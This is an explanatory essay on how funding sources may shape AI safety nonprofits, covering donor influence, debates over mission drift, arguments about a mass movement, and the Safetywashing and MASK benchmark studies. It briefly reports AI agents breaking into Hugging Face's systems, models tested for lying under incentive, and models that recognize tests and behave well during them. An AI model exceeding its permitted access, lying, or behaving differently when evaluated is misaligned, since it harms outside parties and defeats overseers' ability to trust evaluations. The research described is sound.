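*EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that donations from Anthropic employees could weaken oversight without anyone intending it. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many people in AI safety came from it. Suppose each employee gives to the groups whose work seems most sensible. More of them will find it sensible to fund evaluations that feed into the company's policies than campaigns to halt its training runs. The groups doing evaluations will then grow faster, although no donor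 has asked any group to change its views. The essay compares this to a drug company that pays for the institute testing its drugs. Even if the drugs are good and the scientists are honest, the institute becomes less able to report that a drug does not work.

The essay predicts that over the next five years, money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40 percent of the funding for safety nonprofits, and groups that call for binding limits on labs will grow more slowly than average. It also predicts that the budget of METR, a nonprofit that tests models, will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic. Manifund's table is a starting point for checking the first prediction, though it does not separate out gifts from Anthropic employees. It puts the OpenAI Foundation's expected grants at about 13 percent of the 2026 total. People who want binding limits also have sources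 of money. Jaan Tallinn, who founded the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant program, lists speed limits, liability laws and off-switches among his priorities. Yudkowsky and Soares are among the evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a new joint fund that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round.

A 2026 investigation shows why the independence of these groups matters. In July, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes how Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says that such expertise would not exist without philanthropy and that Coefficient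 is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

TNW warns that if AI shares crash, the budget for inspecting AI companies will shrink at the same time. The warning is fair for future funding, but most of Coefficient's present budget comes from an older fortune.

The nonprofits differ in whether they take money from AI companies and the people who work there. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it usually applies stricter limits in practice. Astralis refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees, while Epoch accepts money from labs. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from lab employees. FAR.AI does limit its dependence on any single funder. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five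 principal supporters for its work in 2025, although one is a fund backed by the labs' trade association.

Coefficient sometimes invests in AI and biosecurity companies. It now gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it does not profit when a policy it supports helps one of those companies.

### Why it matters that members do not pay

The members Zald and Ash had in mind mostly paid dues or raised money, so they could punish a change of aim by leaving. In 1973 John McCarthy and Zald described a newer type of American movement organization, in which grants paid for professional staff and the members, if there were any, did little. Leaders of such an organization need to keep a funder rather than satisfy a membership.

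Whether this makes an organization more timid depends on the funder. In a 1986 study of foundation money in the American civil rights movement, J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert found that most of it arrived after the large protests and went to moderate, professional groups. A rich donor with unusual views can make an organization bolder. Berger says that Coefficient took up AI safety ten years ago, when most people found the idea weird. Groups that had to raise small gifts from the public at that time would probably have run out of money.

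Coefficient Giving's staff know their subject far better than the people who sent dimes to the White House to fight polio, so they may notice sooner when a group has stopped doing useful work. But they may make the same mistakes as the people they fund, because funders, researchers, inspectors and the inspected companies draw on a fairly small circle of people. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient praises MATS, a training program whose alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the largest AI companies and government institutes. Coefficient has asked other funders to enter the field and correct its blind spots.

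Generous grants also provide security and well-paid jobs, two of Zald and Ash's three conditions for goal displacement. Coefficient encourages grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for talented people. This is reasonable when labs pay so much, but it gives staff more to lose if a funder leaves.

### Whether groups soften their aims to gain reach

A dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum was about a slower kind of change. A longtime member of the effective altruism movement complained that AI safety groups were playing down their real concern, the possible extinction of humanity, to attract talented staff and important allies. The groups planned to use their influence to address that risk later. The writer thought they would behave like politicians who compromise to win office and then never do what they sought office to do.

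The main example was BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work in AI safety. Its introductory reading on AI risks covered discrimination, copyright and self-driving car accidents before catastrophic risks. The writer had met people who finished the course and still seemed unaware that anyone worried about extinction.

Another member described three ways the plan could go wrong. A group might always find more influence to gather and never decide it was time to use it. Its staff might gradually change their minds, especially if new recruits cared less about extinction and the most worried people left. Or staff might move into circles where worrying about extinction earns no respect and, like most people, still want the respect of those around them.

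Some replies defended the groups. BlueDot had deliberately widened its audience, and a broad reading list is weak evidence of what its staff believe. One person who worked in policy found that colleagues from the movement still cared about doing the most good. This person also thought that events for discussing first principles were growing.

The participants also disagreed about whether funders were to blame. One argued that most nonprofit leaders feel insecure about money and come to believe what suits their funders, and that boards choose leaders who already believe it. The original writer answered that the strongest groups could speak more plainly at little risk, and that Open Philanthropy shared their concern about catastrophe. The participant who raised insecurity then added that some groups soften their message because they cannot rely on funders like Open Philanthropy and must seek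 money elsewhere. If that is right, the grants of 2026 should make groups franker.

All of this is impression and anecdote. A better test would compare a group's early courses, reports and job descriptions with its current ones, and check whether staff who worked on extreme risks had moved to other subjects. If a group still spends most of its money on a concern, leaving it out of an introductory course is weak evidence of drift.

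Funders sometimes react to what people say. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its support from one researcher over public statements it called contrary to its values. The company that runs its grant rounds says it does not want to support people who advocate violence, or work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse." Few people would object to the rule about violence, but the broader standard could discourage a campaigner from using language that is merely angry.

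### Leicht's case against a mass movement

Other people in the field wanted to recruit the public. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that this would do more harm than good. He made the argument in September 2025, shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

His main argument is that a popular movement can't easily change its demands. People join because of a vague idea and a few specific demands, and they judge the movement's success by whether it wins those demands. If the leaders later ask for something else, many followers feel betrayed, and the movement splits. AI policy has to change often because the technology does. A movement built in 2023 around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a fixed limit on the computing power used in training, would have been asking for something unworkable by 2025.

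A cause can change its demands more easily when everyone can see whether the problem is shrinking. Road-safety campaigners can point to the number of deaths when they move from seat belts to speed limits. There is no comparable figure for the risk of extinction, so leaders cannot easily show followers why a new demand is better. Leicht expects that people with more popular grievances, about jobs, the environment or large companies in general, would then take over the movement.

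Leicht also thinks that organizing the public would undermine existing support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, partly because the opposition looked spontaneous. If safety funders had paid to organize that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured. He prefers small groups that each represent a narrow constituency, such as young people or artists.

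In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, several people disagreed. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, thinks experts underestimate the public's ability to follow a complicated subject. She pointed out that climate groups use very different tactics and quarrel constantly but still agree on a single goal, limiting warming. Based on its research, her group also credits Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, with drawing attention to home insulation and helping more moderate groups win policy changes, even though the public disliked the roadblocks.

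Felix de Simone of PauseAI US said that his group welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they accept its proposed solutions. That would guard against a takeover of the group, but it makes the lock-in Leicht describes more likely, because the solutions hold the members together. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK cited the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined public pressure with lobbying. That campaign took twenty years to get its first law, and Miller's colleagues do not think they have that long.

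The nuclear freeze campaign is partial evidence against Leicht's argument, since it narrowed its demand in 1985 without falling apart, though by then it no longer drew large crowds. Small expert groups can also face a backlash when they change position. Anthropic had no mass following when it withdrew its promise to pause, but people who had relied on the promise still felt betrayed.

### When a test score becomes the aim

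Goal displacement also happens in research. A safety benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks meant to measure whether a model is safe. Researchers who want grants and publications have good reason to raise models' scores, and they may keep doing so even if the scores have little to do with safety.

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety, suspected that many safety benchmarks mainly measured a model's general capability, and they tested this in *Safetywashing*. If so, labs would raise their scores simply by building more capable models, and could present that as progress on safety.

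They gave dozens of models ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills. They combined each model's results into one capability score, weighting the tests so that the score preserved as much of the difference between models as possible. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking.

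A made-up example with five models shows the calculation:

| Model | Capability score | Truthfulness test | Resistance to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 31 | 70 |
| B | 35 | 40 | 45 |
| C | 50 | 58 | 62 |
| D | 65 | 55 | 81 |
| E | 80 | 72 | 50 |

With 1 as the lowest score, models A to E rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on truthfulness. Only C and D differ, by one place each, so the squared differences add up to 2. The rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24), or 0.9, where 5 is the number of models and 24 is 5² − 1. Someone who knew only the capability scores could predict the truthfulness ranking almost perfectly. On resistance to misuse, the models rank 4, 1, 3, 5, 2. The squared differences add up to 20 and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 20) ÷ (5 × 24), or zero, so the capability scores would not help predict that ranking.

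Ren and colleagues found that scores on some well-known safety benchmarks had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability. One was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The correlation was much weaker for tests of whether users could trick a model into giving harmful help. More capable models scored as less safe on a test of dangerous knowledge because they knew more that could help someone build a weapon. The researchers recommended that anyone proposing a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that safety researchers concentrate on problems that gains in capability will not solve.

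A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. For example, a model that makes fewer factual mistakes is safer for someone asking about medicine. But a nonprofit adds little by working on something that every lab will improve anyway, so the result matters for deciding how to spend scarce money. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is useful, since a test that produced random scores would also have one.

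Ren and others followed their own advice in 2025 with a benchmark called MASK, which separates honesty from knowledge. It compares a model's answers to neutral questions, which establish what the model believes, with its answers in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. Larger models scored higher on knowledge but not on honesty. The same year, a team led by Andrew Bean at the Oxford Internet Institute reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, on safety and much else. Many did not clearly define what they were meant to measure, and only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models. Better definitions will not help when models recognize a test and behave well during it.
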